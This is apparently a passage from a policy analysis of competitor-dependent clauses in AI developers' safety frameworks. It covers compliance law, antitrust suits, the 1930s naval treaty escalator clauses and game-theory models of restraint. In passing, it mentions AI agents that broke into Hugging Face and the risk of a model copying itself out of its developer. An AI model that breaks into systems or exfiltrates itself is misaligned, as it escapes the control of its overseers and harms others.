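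One clause in the Code does relax a commitment outright. It exempts a model from the whole security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The trigger is a public fact, so no company has to accuse another of carelessness. As with Google DeepMind's comparison of security levels, the reasoning is sound for the risk of theft but weaker for the risk that a model copies itself out of the company. The commitment also doesn't specify how to compare a model that is worse than the best open one at programming but better at biology.

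Other parts of the Code require more of a provider because of what other developers do. A serious incident involving a similar model can oblige a provider to reassess its own framework or update its report on a model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for instance, a signatory with similar agents might have had to check whether its own risks were still acceptable. Frameworks must also be at least "state-of-the-art", so when one company finds a better way to manage risk, the standard for the others can rise. This resembles Anthropic's promise to adopt a competitor's better safeguards, except that a regulator can ask whether a signatory has done so.

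### The compliance documents

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a legal compliance document separate from their voluntary safety policy. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework, published on May 28, 2026, as its framework under California law. At the time, OpenAI said that its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

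The document contains no competitor clause. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, unless further measures sufficiently minimise that risk. The document does not include or list as an exception Section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, which lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards when a rival is careless.

Suppose OpenAI used section 4.3 to require a model to refuse only 80% of dangerous requests instead of 95%. It would have followed its voluntary policy, but it would still have to find the remaining risk acceptable under the compliance document. If it released the model without doing so, California's attorney general could seek a penalty, and OpenAI could not use section 4.3 as a defence.

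How much protection this gives depends on the word "acceptable", which OpenAI does not quantify. Its reasons for accepting a risk draw on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group, which also considers the baseline risk from other developers' models under the Preparedness Framework. A rival's release could therefore influence the legal assessment without OpenAI ever mentioning section 4.3. The published document for Europe is also only a summary of a fuller framework, which could contain more about competitors.

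Anthropic's equivalent is its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. According to Anthropic's July 2026 account of its commitments, the framework covers some dangers that the Responsible Scaling Policy's thresholds do not, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Neither that account nor the framework's announcement mentions an exception for competitors' conduct. Both are summaries, so they are weaker evidence than OpenAI's full text.

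In the announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments "as competition intensifies". About two months later, it removed its promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy and acknowledged there that it was also giving up a commitment to reduce its models' absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did. It made both changes openly and discussed them at length. But it had classed that policy as voluntary, so the legal duty to justify changes probably did not apply to the best-known commitment it has dropped.

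If the clauses appear only in the voluntary documents, a relaxing clause gives a developer no legal permission to fall below its compliance framework. The framework is then a useful minimum, though the developer wrote it. But nobody can penalise a company for ignoring a matching clause that appears only in those documents. If Anthropic had a clear lead and declined to delay, for example, it would break a promise in Appendix A of its voluntary policy without violating its compliance framework.

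An attorney general might argue that the voluntary policies also count as frameworks under SB 53, which defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. That argument is harder to make because the companies designated different documents as their frameworks. Anthropic could remove the doubt by copying Appendix A into its compliance framework. Its lawyers would probably object, since a court might then have to interpret phrases such as "clear evidence" and "significant lead".

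### Agreements and separate policies

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not stop a company from slowing down on its own, even if the company watches its rivals and expects them to do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need to allege more than parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy.

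Suppose Anthropic decides to wait 90 days before using each new model in its research. OpenAI notices and decides that it can now wait too without falling behind. Those are separate decisions. If their chief executives had settled on 90 days by phone, that would be an agreement, even if nobody signed anything.

A public promise to wait if others wait is harder to classify. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named them all as recipients and asked for restrictions on cheap screenings. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court held that knowingly joining such a plan could amount to a conspiracy even without a prior agreement among them. If several AI companies each published a promise to wait 90 days if the others did, a plaintiff could argue that the companies had invited each other to join a common plan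 and had accepted.

A matching clause works better if rivals know exactly what they must do and what they will get in return, but that precision also makes it look more like an offer. Anthropic's present clauses are probably safe, partly because they are vague and don't require a reply. Relaxing clauses carry little antitrust risk because they free a company to compete harder. OpenAI's Charter pledge carries the most risk because it requires an actual deal with a competitor.

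Good intentions are not a complete defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would have a better chance of defending a narrow technical standard, such as a minimum test before release, because they could show its benefits without asking a court to disapprove of competition.

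### *Buist v. Anthropic*

In the first prominent test of these questions, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, 2026, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes the claimed injury as a loss in the value of the consumers' subscriptions. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages.

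The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. According to Stan, the plaintiffs allege that Amodei's September essay was the offer. He had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that OpenAI's decision to proceed without one proves intent.

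Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs most because it is evidence of direct contact, not only of similar opinions. But companies can work together on safety without agreeing on how fast to improve their models, and the plaintiffs need to show an agreement on speed. They would also have to show how much better their subscriptions would have been without that agreement. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

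The case was still at the complaint stage on October 3, and no court had certified a class (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Even a weak case could discourage cooperation, since a company's lawyers may advise against further talks while it is pending. The companies might then rely more on separate policies that respond to one another, which are legally safer but much harder to verify.

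Congress could remove the problem with a broad enough antitrust exemption. The Banks-Schiff bill proposes an exemption. An exemption that covered only the exchange of safety information would let companies compare jailbreaks or agree on how to measure capability, but they would still risk antitrust liability if they used that measure to set a joint limit on training.

### A common legal floor

A law that imposed the same minimum safeguards on every developer would remove the need for an agreement. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous releases, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026, described three major proposals along these lines from members of Congress, none of which had become law. Each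 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place.

The federal proposals differ in how far they would set minimum safety requirements. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so any minimum would depend on when the regulator chose to intervene. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

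A legal floor on safeguards would weaken the case for clauses that let developers relax their commitments. A careful developer would lose fewer customers to careless ones, because all developers would have to pay for the minimum safeguards. The baseline risk would also be lower. If a regulator had blocked the rival's unguarded model in the earlier example, the 4% risk would not exist, so the second developer's model would add its full 3% and the developer could no longer call its contribution small.

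The argument for relaxing safeguards would still apply to competitors outside the law's reach. A foreign company could publish the weights of a dangerous model, and Americans could download them. A regulator would then have to decide whether that release made it acceptable for an American company to offer a similar model with weaker safeguards. If the regulator judged each model by its marginal risk, it would make the reasoning behind the relaxing clauses part of the law. Congress could prevent this by specifying that the baseline does not include other AI models, as California and New York already do in their definitions of catastrophic risk.

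## A precedent that was used: the naval treaties of 1930 and 1936

Competitors outside the rules were also the main difficulty for naval arms control in the 1930s. The leading naval powers limited their warships by treaty, but each wanted to be free to build more if a country outside the treaty did. They therefore added relaxing clauses, then called escalator clauses, and invoked them several times. No AI developer is known to have invoked a relaxing clause.

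### The 1930 clause and the old destroyers

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines that the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan could keep. France and Italy did not accept these limits. Article 21, in the official text held by the National Library of New Zealand, applied when a party's security was "in the opinion of that Party materially affected by new construction" by a country not bound by the limits. That party had to notify the other two, "specifying particularly the proposed increases and the reasons therefor", and could then exceed its total without waiting or getting anyone's consent. The other two could make a proportionate increase, whether or not the new ships affected them.

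Britain announced on July 15, 1936, that it would use the article, according to Papers Past's *Naval Strength*, a newspaper report of the time. It wanted to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers beyond its allowance of 150,000 tons. The United States followed "very reluctantly," keeping the same amount (the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies*, 1936). Japan kept 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines (Papers Past's *Old Naval Vessels*). Britain's claim therefore led to about 107,000 tons of extra ships across the three navies.

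The ships were old, though, and the treaty was due to expire on December 31. In *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*, the US ambassador reported that the British did not consider the effects of Japan's extra submarines "very alarming".

The parties also came to read the article loosely. Britain had claimed extra destroyers, which did not obviously entitle Japan to extra submarines, so in December Japan prepared to invoke Article 21 on its own behalf. It did so at an American suggestion, and cited Britain's decision to keep some old cruisers (Turner and Dooman, in *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*). But the article covered only building by countries not bound by the limits, and Britain was bound by them. Sir Samuel Hoare, the minister in charge of the British navy, defended keeping the cruisers by citing "the deterioration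 of the general international situation" (Hansard, *HC Deb 17 December 1936 vol 318 cc2632-4*, 1936). The United States did not object. All three navies wanted to keep old ships, so none had much reason to insist on the article's wording.

### The 1936 treaty

Japan withdrew from the talks on a replacement treaty on January 15, 1936, after failing to win support for its own plan for a comprehensive limit on naval armaments, according to the chronology on ibiblio. The United States, Britain and France signed the second London treaty on March 25. They gave up limits on the size of whole fleets but kept limits on individual ships. Article 4, as reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 14 inches.

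The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington naval treaty of 1922 (the 1936 treaty's three signatories, plus Italy and Japan) failed to accept the lower limit by April 1, 1937, at the latest. This was a matching clause, because the stricter rule applied only if all five accepted it. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors if all of them have strong safety measures works in much the same way.

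Article 25 of the 1936 treaty was the relaxing clause. The table applies the six questions to it and to its 1930 predecessor. In this comparison, an upper limit on ships corresponds to a minimum level of safeguards.

| Question | Article 21 (1930) | Article 25 (1936) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | An outsider's new ships affect a party's security | An outsider authorises, builds or acquires a ship that exceeds the treaty's limits |
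| Who decides? | The party that wants more ships | Each party judges what its security requires, and nobody has to certify the trigger |
| What changes? | That party may exceed its total, and the others may increase theirs in proportion | After three months, every party may exceed the limits on size and guns |
| What floor remains? | The increases that the party specified, plus the others' proportionate increases | Only what the parties agree on in consultation |
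| What must a party disclose? | The increases and the reasons | The "nature and extent of the proposed departures" and the reasons, then details of each ship before laying its keel |
| Is the change later reversed? | No provision | No, the freedom lasts until the treaty expires at the end of 1942 |

The main improvement was that the parties had to consult during the three months and try to agree on "reducing to a minimum the extent of the departures". OpenAI's and Anthropic's relaxing clauses have no equivalent. But the drafters did not provide for restoring the limits if the outsider scrapped its ships, although they had thought about restoration in Article 24, which required parties that suspended their obligations in wartime to consult afterwards on when to resume them.

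### From 14-inch to 16-inch guns

Britain formally asked Japan to accept the 14-inch limit on January 18, 1937. Japan replied that it opposed limits on the type of ship without limits on numbers (Hull, 1937, *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*). This had some logic, since a country that cannot afford as many ships as its rivals may want each one to be more powerful. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that Japan had given its final refusal on March 27 (Hansard, 1937, *HC Deb 07 April 1937 vol 322 cc169-70*), five days before the deadline. The limit then rose to 16 inches without anyone having to invoke a clause or prove what Japan was building.

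The United States tried to keep the lower limit anyway. In June it told the other Washington powers that it would keep to 14-inch guns if they did, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*. Japan again refused, and the United States gave its two new battleships 16-inch guns.

Britain kept 14-inch guns in its five new battleships. It had laid down the first two on January 1, 1937, three months before the deadline, and thought its new gun was good enough whatever Japan decided (Papers Past's *Naval Gun Limitation* (1937)). Britain had to order before it knew which limit would apply, so it observed the stricter one while others did not.

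### What the parties knew about Japan's ships

Foreign governments had little direct evidence of Japan's plans. In late 1936, naval attachés in Tokyo suspected that Japan would build at least one battleship as large as 50,000 tons (U.S. State Department's *500.A15A5/846*). But Japan stopped exchanging information once the earlier treaties expired.

On February 5, 1938, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for assurances. They cited "persistent and cumulative reports" that it was building, or meant to build, ships beyond the limits (Hansard's *HC Deb 07 February 1938 vol 331 cc646-8* (1938)). Britain asked for a reply by February 20 and warned that it would treat silence or an inadequate answer as confirmation of the reports, according to the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938).

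Japan refused on February 12. It saw "no logical reasoning" in the assumption that withholding information meant it was exceeding the limits, according to Papers Past's *Naval Building*, and offered to discuss limits on the size of fleets instead. Japan had a point, because a navy can have other reasons for secrecy, but it could easily have ended the dispute if it had been building within the limits. Its ambassador in London asked, apparently on his own initiative, what assurances would be enough, but his inquiry did not lead to an agreement. The Foreign Office wanted a statement that Japan had no ships outside the limits and did not intend to build any, with maximum tonnages and gun sizes, which it was willing to keep out of the newspapers (Johnson, in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*).

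The lack of proof caused a dispute in Washington. The navy wanted to use Article 25, but Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the 1936 conference, doubted that anyone could certify that Japan had authorised or built an oversized ship. He preferred Article 26, which required only a change of circumstances (Moffat, in *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*). But Article 26 only let a country change that year's building programme, so it would not have allowed larger battleships. On March 8 Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, admitted there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese breach (Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). France could not confirm one either.

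Hull still thought Article 26 was legally safer, but agreed to use Article 25 if the other parties did. He proposed telling them that Japan's refusal to deny the reports left no alternative but to accept them (Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*). The treaty required an actual oversized ship before the clause could be invoked, but the parties relied on rumours that Japan had refused to deny.

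The suspicions about the ship were correct, as Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, three months before the request for assurances. It displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, so even the attachés' figure of 50,000 tons was too low. OpenAI's condition that it must "rigorously confirm" what a rival has done would have blocked the use of Article 25 in March 1938, even though the trigger had occurred. The three governments' looser standard would also have let them proceed if Japan had been secretive without exceeding the treaty's limits.

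### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

Britain and the United States published their notices on April 1, 1938. The article required each country to state precisely how far it meant to depart from the treaty, but Britain wrote that the extent would depend on the consultations (Papers Past's *Navy Strength*). *The Times* wrote of "a bare possibility" that events during the three-month wait would make larger ships unnecessary (Papers Past's *Naval Expansion*). Britain repeatedly asked Japan for a sign that it would stay within 35,000 tons but received none.

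The consultations mattered more for the parties' dealings with one another. In March the United States had said it did not want any new upper limit on the size or guns of its battleships. At a meeting on April 12, the British argued that even a high limit was better than none. The French feared that without a limit, other European navies would start building larger battleships and larger ships of other types (Kennedy, in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*).

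On May 3, Hull accepted a limit of 45,000 tons as the lowest the United States could agree to, and kept the 16-inch limit on guns. He later said that the United States had agreed to any limit largely because of British arguments, and that the alternative was for each country to keep "complete freedom" (Hull).

On June 30, Britain, France and the United States signed the new limit, which raised the maximum size of a battleship by 29%. Duff Cooper, by then navy minister, told Parliament that the figure was higher than Britain had wanted (Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938)). Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European powers would too. France would stay at 35,000 unless a European country other than Britain went higher (Papers Past's *New Battleships*). Germany signed a parallel agreement with Britain the same day, and the Soviet Union signed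 one in early July (Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938)). Italy joined the main protocol on December 2 (UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938)).

### Did the clause wreck the treaty?

Britain had feared that forcing others to invoke the clause would "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", and in January 1937 it planned to warn Japan of this (Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*). Three months later, after Japan refused the gun limit, a member of Parliament told Eden that the treaty was worth "practically nil", but Eden denied it.

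The treaty lasted longer than either prediction had suggested. It gave the parties no general right to withdraw before the end of 1942, so without Article 25 the United States would have had to accept smaller battleships than Japan's, break the treaty or persuade the others to amend it. Instead the parties raised one limit and kept the others, including those on aircraft carriers and submarines. Davis had worried that abandoning the limits for every type of ship would make a future disarmament treaty much harder to negotiate.

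Historians give this favourable view some support. The naval history site Navy General Board describes the clause as a hedge by democracies that suspected Japan but lacked the evidence to accuse it. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) studies attempts to maintain naval limits despite Anglo-American rivalry and later threats from Japan and Germany. Neither account attributes the trouble to the clause itself.

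It is harder to say how much the treaty still restrained anyone. The United States chose 45,000 tons after studying its own needs, so the new limit may have prevented very little American building. The limit had been in force only 14 months when war began in Europe, and by then Germany had denounced its naval agreement with Britain. The clause probably kept the remaining parties in the treaty longer, but under a limit that suited the party most eager to exceed the old one.

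### The European Union's offer of a 30% cut

The European Union made a matching offer on climate change that never took effect. In 2009 it committed to cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020. It offered to make the cut 30% if other developed countries made comparable reductions and developing countries contributed adequately. The EU did not define "comparable" precisely and would have judged for itself whether others had done enough.

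The EU had promised the 20% cut whatever others did, so when its offer to go further failed, only the extra ten points were lost. The 14-inch gun limit failed in a similar way, because one refusal can defeat a rule that needs everyone's agreement. In both cases the weaker rule remained in force.

### How far the comparison holds

The signatories of the 1936 treaty declared in Article 29 that none of its provisions should be a precedent for any future treaty. They were presumably referring to naval treaties, but there are also good reasons to be cautious about using the treaty as a precedent for AI.

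The naval treaties were binding agreements between states, so the United States needed a legal basis for exceeding 35,000 tons and had to notify governments that could object. Anthropic faced no such requirements when it rewrote its policy.

Ships are also easier to check than safeguards. A battleship takes years to build and has a measurable size, whereas an outsider cannot see how well a company monitors its models. Even so, Japan kept the size of *Yamato* secret, and Germany told Britain that *Bismarck* displaced 35,000 tons when it actually displaced over 41,000.

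The clauses also differ in purpose. A navy could use a larger battleship to fight a rival's larger battleship, so exceeding the limit was at least a form of defence. An AI company that weakens its filters because a rival has none does not protect anyone from the rival's model.

Finally, a battleship took several years to build, so a navy lost little by consulting for three months, but an AI developer could lose its entire lead in that time.

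## Whether the clauses make restraint more or less stable

There is so little record of these clauses being used that arguments about their effects rest mostly on incentives. The examples below use invented numbers. They cannot predict what any company will do, but they help identify when a clause would make restraint more or less stable.

### Two developers, strict or lax

Suppose two developers must each choose strict or lax safeguards without knowing the other's choice. The table gives a developer's payoff, counting its profits and any harm it would suffer itself.

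| | Other developer is strict | Other developer is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 0 |
| Lax | 3 | 2 |

In a simple model, two developers each choose strict or lax safeguards. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both are strict and 2 if both are lax. If only one is strict, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. A developer that thinks its rival will be strict with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from being strict and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from being lax. Strict is the better choice only if *p* is above 2/3. A developer that is 60% sure its rival will be strict will therefore choose lax safeguards, although it would rather both were strict.

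The payoff for being lax alone could be 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the faster developer would capture most of the market. Being lax then brings 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from being strict, however likely the rival is to be strict. Each developer therefore chooses lax safeguards and gets 2, although each would get 4 if both were strict.

Game theorists call the version with a 3 a stag hunt and the version with a 5 a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models handle such games, treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and capability races as a prisoner's dilemma. The same two companies could face both games. A filter that annoys a few customers gives a lax rival only a small advantage, but a year's delay shortly before AGI could give that rival an enormous one.

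In the stag hunt, good information is enough, because a developer that can see its rival is strict wants to be strict too. In the prisoner's dilemma, even certainty about the rival does not help, so the developers need a binding conditional promise. If one developer is bound to copy the other, the other will choose to be strict, because it gets 4 if both are strict and 2 if neither is. The promise must be binding because a developer whose rival has committed to being strict would gain a point by breaking its word. Companies can amend their safety frameworks whenever they like, so their present clauses are least reliable in the prisoner's dilemma, where developers need them most.

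### How a relaxing clause could deter a rival

The developers in the example choose only once, but a real developer can respond when it finds that a rival is lax. With a relaxing clause, it announces that response in advance, which Mowshowitz saw as a deterrent in OpenAI's version. The clause makes lax safeguards less rewarding and strict ones less risky to adopt.

Suppose both developers have such a clause, and each needs a quarter of the period to notice what the other has done and respond. A strict developer facing a lax rival gets 0 for the first quarter and 2 after that, for an average of 1.5. The rival gets 3 for the first quarter and 2 after that, for an average of 2.25. A developer should then start out strict if it sees more than a 22% chance that the other will, compared with 67% without the clauses. If noticing and responding takes a fraction *f* of the period, the required probability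 is 2*f*/(2 + *f*). If a developer gets 5 instead of 3 for being lax alone, it is 2*f*/(2 − *f*).

| Part of the period before a response | Required probability if lax alone pays 3 | Required probability if lax alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 22% | 29% |
| One half | 40% | 67% |
| Three quarters | 55% | Strict is never best |
| No response | 67% | Strict is never best |

Restraint can therefore hold even in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if developers respond quickly when a competitor abandons it. The calculation also assumes that there is still something to compete for when they respond. If a few months' head start decided who built AGI, relaxing commitments afterwards would not punish the developer that moved first.

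Shops' promises to match a competitor's lower price have a similar logic. They can discourage price cuts, even though they seem likely to start a price war, because a rival that expects others to match its cut has less reason to make one. Robbiano's *Price–matching Guarantees in the Age of Algorithms* describes one strand of economic theory in which these guarantees are implicit threats against undercutting and help firms keep prices high. High prices hurt shoppers, but the public would benefit if the same kind of threat kept safeguards high.

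The evidence on price-matching promises by shops is mixed. Hess and Gerstner (1988), in *Price-Matching Policies*, studied grocery stores in a market where several had promised to match the cheapest supermarket, and concluded that the promises helped supermarkets avoid competing on price. But *An Experimental Examination of Competitor-Based Price Matching Guarantees* calls the empirical literature "both scarce and inconclusive". *Consumer Heterogeneity and Competitive Price-Matching Guarantees* shows that prices and profits can be lower when every store makes the promise. It also notes that Crazy Eddie and Nobody Beats the Wiz, two American chains that researchers often cited as examples of collusion, later went bankrupt or filed for bankruptcy protection.

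Shops can also respond to a rival faster than AI developers can, because prices are public and a customer who finds a lower one will demand the difference at once. A developer may need months to learn that a rival has weakened its monitoring, and may never find out.

OpenAI's clause also differs in that OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the rival, so it cannot match the rival completely. The Centre for Competition Policy (2013) drew a comparable distinction between British supermarkets. Sainsbury's and Tesco's promises to match prices brought their prices together, while Asda's promise to undercut its rivals could preserve a gap. Under OpenAI's promise, a careless developer would keep part of its advantage even after OpenAI responded. OpenAI's remaining protections are good for the public if the threat fails, but they make the threat slightly weaker.

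### What people do in a race experiment

There is some direct evidence that people in a race respond to one another in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which extends the game to more than two companies, points out that unsafe development has a higher payoff within any single round whatever the other player does.

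Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest statistical model, other things being equal. They were also more likely to switch to safe development after a safe choice by their opponent. Players who had fallen behind took more risks than those who were ahead. These findings come from exploratory analysis of people playing a game, not running companies. The data supported neither of the study's two main preregistered predictions, which were that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that people's general attitude to risk would matter.

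The results support part of the case for clauses that let a developer relax its safety commitments in response to a competitor, since a player who expects retaliation has a reason to hold back. But retaliation also spread unsafe behaviour between players. A clause announced in advance could work better than the players' retaliation if it made the threat clearer, although a developer that has fallen behind may take the risk anyway.

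Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model in which more successful strategies spread. At its reference settings, always choosing the unsafe option did best when the maximum private risk was 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to start unsafe and then copy the opponent. Starting safe and then copying did best only at 90%. This suggests that responding in kind supports safety mainly when those who take the risk bear much of the harm. Most victims of an attack planned with an AI model would be outside the company that built it, so AI developers may be closer to the 10% case. Liability for such harm would move them toward the 90% case, and could do more for restraint than careful drafting of a clause.

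### Credible promises and a place at the frontier

Supporters of relaxing clauses can also argue that a conditional promise is easier to believe. In the first table, a strict developer facing a lax rival gets 0 and could get 2 by becoming lax too. Few people would trust an unconditional promise to stay strict in that position, and a developer that promises only what it can bear is less likely to break its word.

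This argument is reasonable for extreme cases, but Anthropic had a broad exception from 2024 and still replaced the commitment it qualified. An exception can also make a promise less believable when the developer decides whether it applies. Suppose a rival thinks there is an 85% chance that a developer wants to be strict, but a 25% chance that it will find an excuse to relax anyway. The chance that it stays strict is 0.85 × 0.75, or 64%. A rival that cannot respond in time needs that chance to be at least 67% to stay strict itself, so the loose exception is enough to make it choose lax safeguards. A narrow exception with a clear trigger would lower the chance much less.

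The remaining argument, from Amodei, is that a careful developer does more good if it stays at the frontier. In an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policies, Amodei said the forces that push the industry to improve are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier" (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

Suppose five rivals each pose a 1% annual risk, and a careful developer at the frontier persuades each to cut it by a tenth, which lowers the total risk by half a percentage point. If the developer must relax its own safeguards to stay at the frontier, the trade is worthwhile if this adds 0.3 points of risk, but probably not if it adds 0.7 or if two rivals relax their safeguards in response. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, and the developer has a commercial reason to be optimistic about them.

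Amodei's own record complicates the argument. In the same reply, he listed strong biological safeguards and support for state AI laws among the steps that had cost Anthropic commercially over the past year. Anthropic remained at the frontier anyway, which suggests that a developer can be quite cautious before it needs an exception. Calvin's complaints included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy internal spending to speed up AI research. Amodei considers these ordinary business, but they are also part of staying at the frontier, and they put pressure on everyone else.

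### How far safeguards could fall

Imagine a scale of safeguards from 0 to 10, where 10 is the strictest, with two careful developers at 10 and a third at 3. If both careful developers have a relaxing clause with the floor "more protective than the rival", each may drop to just above 3 but no further. If the third developer then falls to 1, the floor for the other two falls to just above 1.

Whether a clause is worth that danger depends on how often the threat works. Suppose all three developers start at 10 and the third is considering dropping to 3. Without a clause, it drops and the others stay, for a total of 23 points. With a clause, the threat may keep all three at 10, for a total of 30, or it may fail and leave them all at about 3, for a total of 9. Compared with having no clause, success gains 7 points and failure loses 14, so the threat has to work more than two-thirds of the time.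 If the careful developers could not go below 7, failure would lose only 6 points, and the threat would have to work more than about 46% of the time.

Adding up the points is crude. It overstates the harm from relaxing protections against misuse, because attackers may all use the weakest model anyway, but it works better for loss-of-control risks.

Careful developers can also weaken each other's safeguards by mistake. Suppose only the two at 10 remain, and they take turns adjusting their safeguards. Each underestimates the other's level by 1 point and sets its own 0.5 points above that estimate. The first developer reads the other's 10 as 9 and moves to 9.5. The second reads this as 8.5 and moves to 9. The level falls by 0.5 a turn and reaches 5 after ten turns, although neither has lied and each believes throughout that it is the more careful of the two.

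Requiring a margin larger than the estimation error stops developers from repeatedly lowering their safeguards because they underestimate each other's. Suppose each developer had to stay 1.5 points above its estimate of its competitor's safeguards. A developer that estimated 9 when the true level was 10 would need to be at 10.5 or higher, so it could not use the clause to go below its competitor's level.

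Safeguards can fall even if the errors average out to zero. Suppose that half the readings are 1 point too low and half are 1 point too high. A developer may relax its safeguards after a low reading but does not have to do anything after a high one. With the original margin of 0.5, the lower of the two would still reach 5, in about 29 turns on average.

Errors of this size are plausible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safety frameworks differ in how they define risk levels, how often developers test, how much room they leave between a warning sign and a threshold, and how comprehensive their safeguards are. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that differences between thresholds make it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed one or to compare requirements across companies. A company also knows its own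 system's strengths far better than a rival's, so it probably underrates rivals more often than it overrates them.

### How small risks add up

A relaxing clause based on marginal risk can fail even if every developer measures correctly, because small additions accumulate. Suppose existing models create a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and ten developers each add 0.1 percentage points, doubling the risk to 2%. Over ten years at that level, the chance of at least one attack would be about 18%, compared with about 10% at the original level.

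Each addition also looks smaller as the total grows. The first model raises the risk by a tenth, while the last raises it from 1.9% to 2%, or by about a nineteenth. A rule that let each developer add up to a tenth of the current risk would be even worse, because the permitted addition would grow with every release. After ten developers had used their full allowance, the risk would be 1.1¹⁰ times the original 1%, or about 2.6%.

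Developers can also undercount the risk they add when they release at about the same time. Suppose two similar models would each add 3 points if released alone, but 3.5 together because attackers would mostly use them for the same things. If both developers are about to release, each can treat the other's model as part of the baseline and report an addition of only half a point. Their reports would add up to 1 point, when the true increase was 3.5. Anthropic's 2024 clause allowed this reasoning because it also covered a rival that was still on track to cross a threshold.

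*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers have no shared baseline, so outsiders cannot fix this by adding up what developers publish. A common limit on the total added risk would work better. If governments decided that new models could together add half a point, ten developers could have 0.05 points each. The allowance would have to be divided in advance. Otherwise, the first five developers to release a model adding 0.1 points would use it up, which would give every developer a new reason to hurry.

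### Why matching clauses may rarely take effect

Accumulation is less of a problem for matching clauses, which can only make a developer stricter, but these clauses may never apply. Suppose a developer promises strong safeguards if all five of its main rivals have them. All five do, but the developer has only an independent 80% chance of establishing this for each one. The probability that the trigger is met is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

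The same uncertainty makes relaxing clauses easier to use. If each of the five rivals has a 20% chance of looking careless, the chance that at least one does is 67%. Each new competitor therefore makes a relaxing clause more likely to apply and this kind of matching clause less likely to apply, even if the newcomer is as careful as the others.

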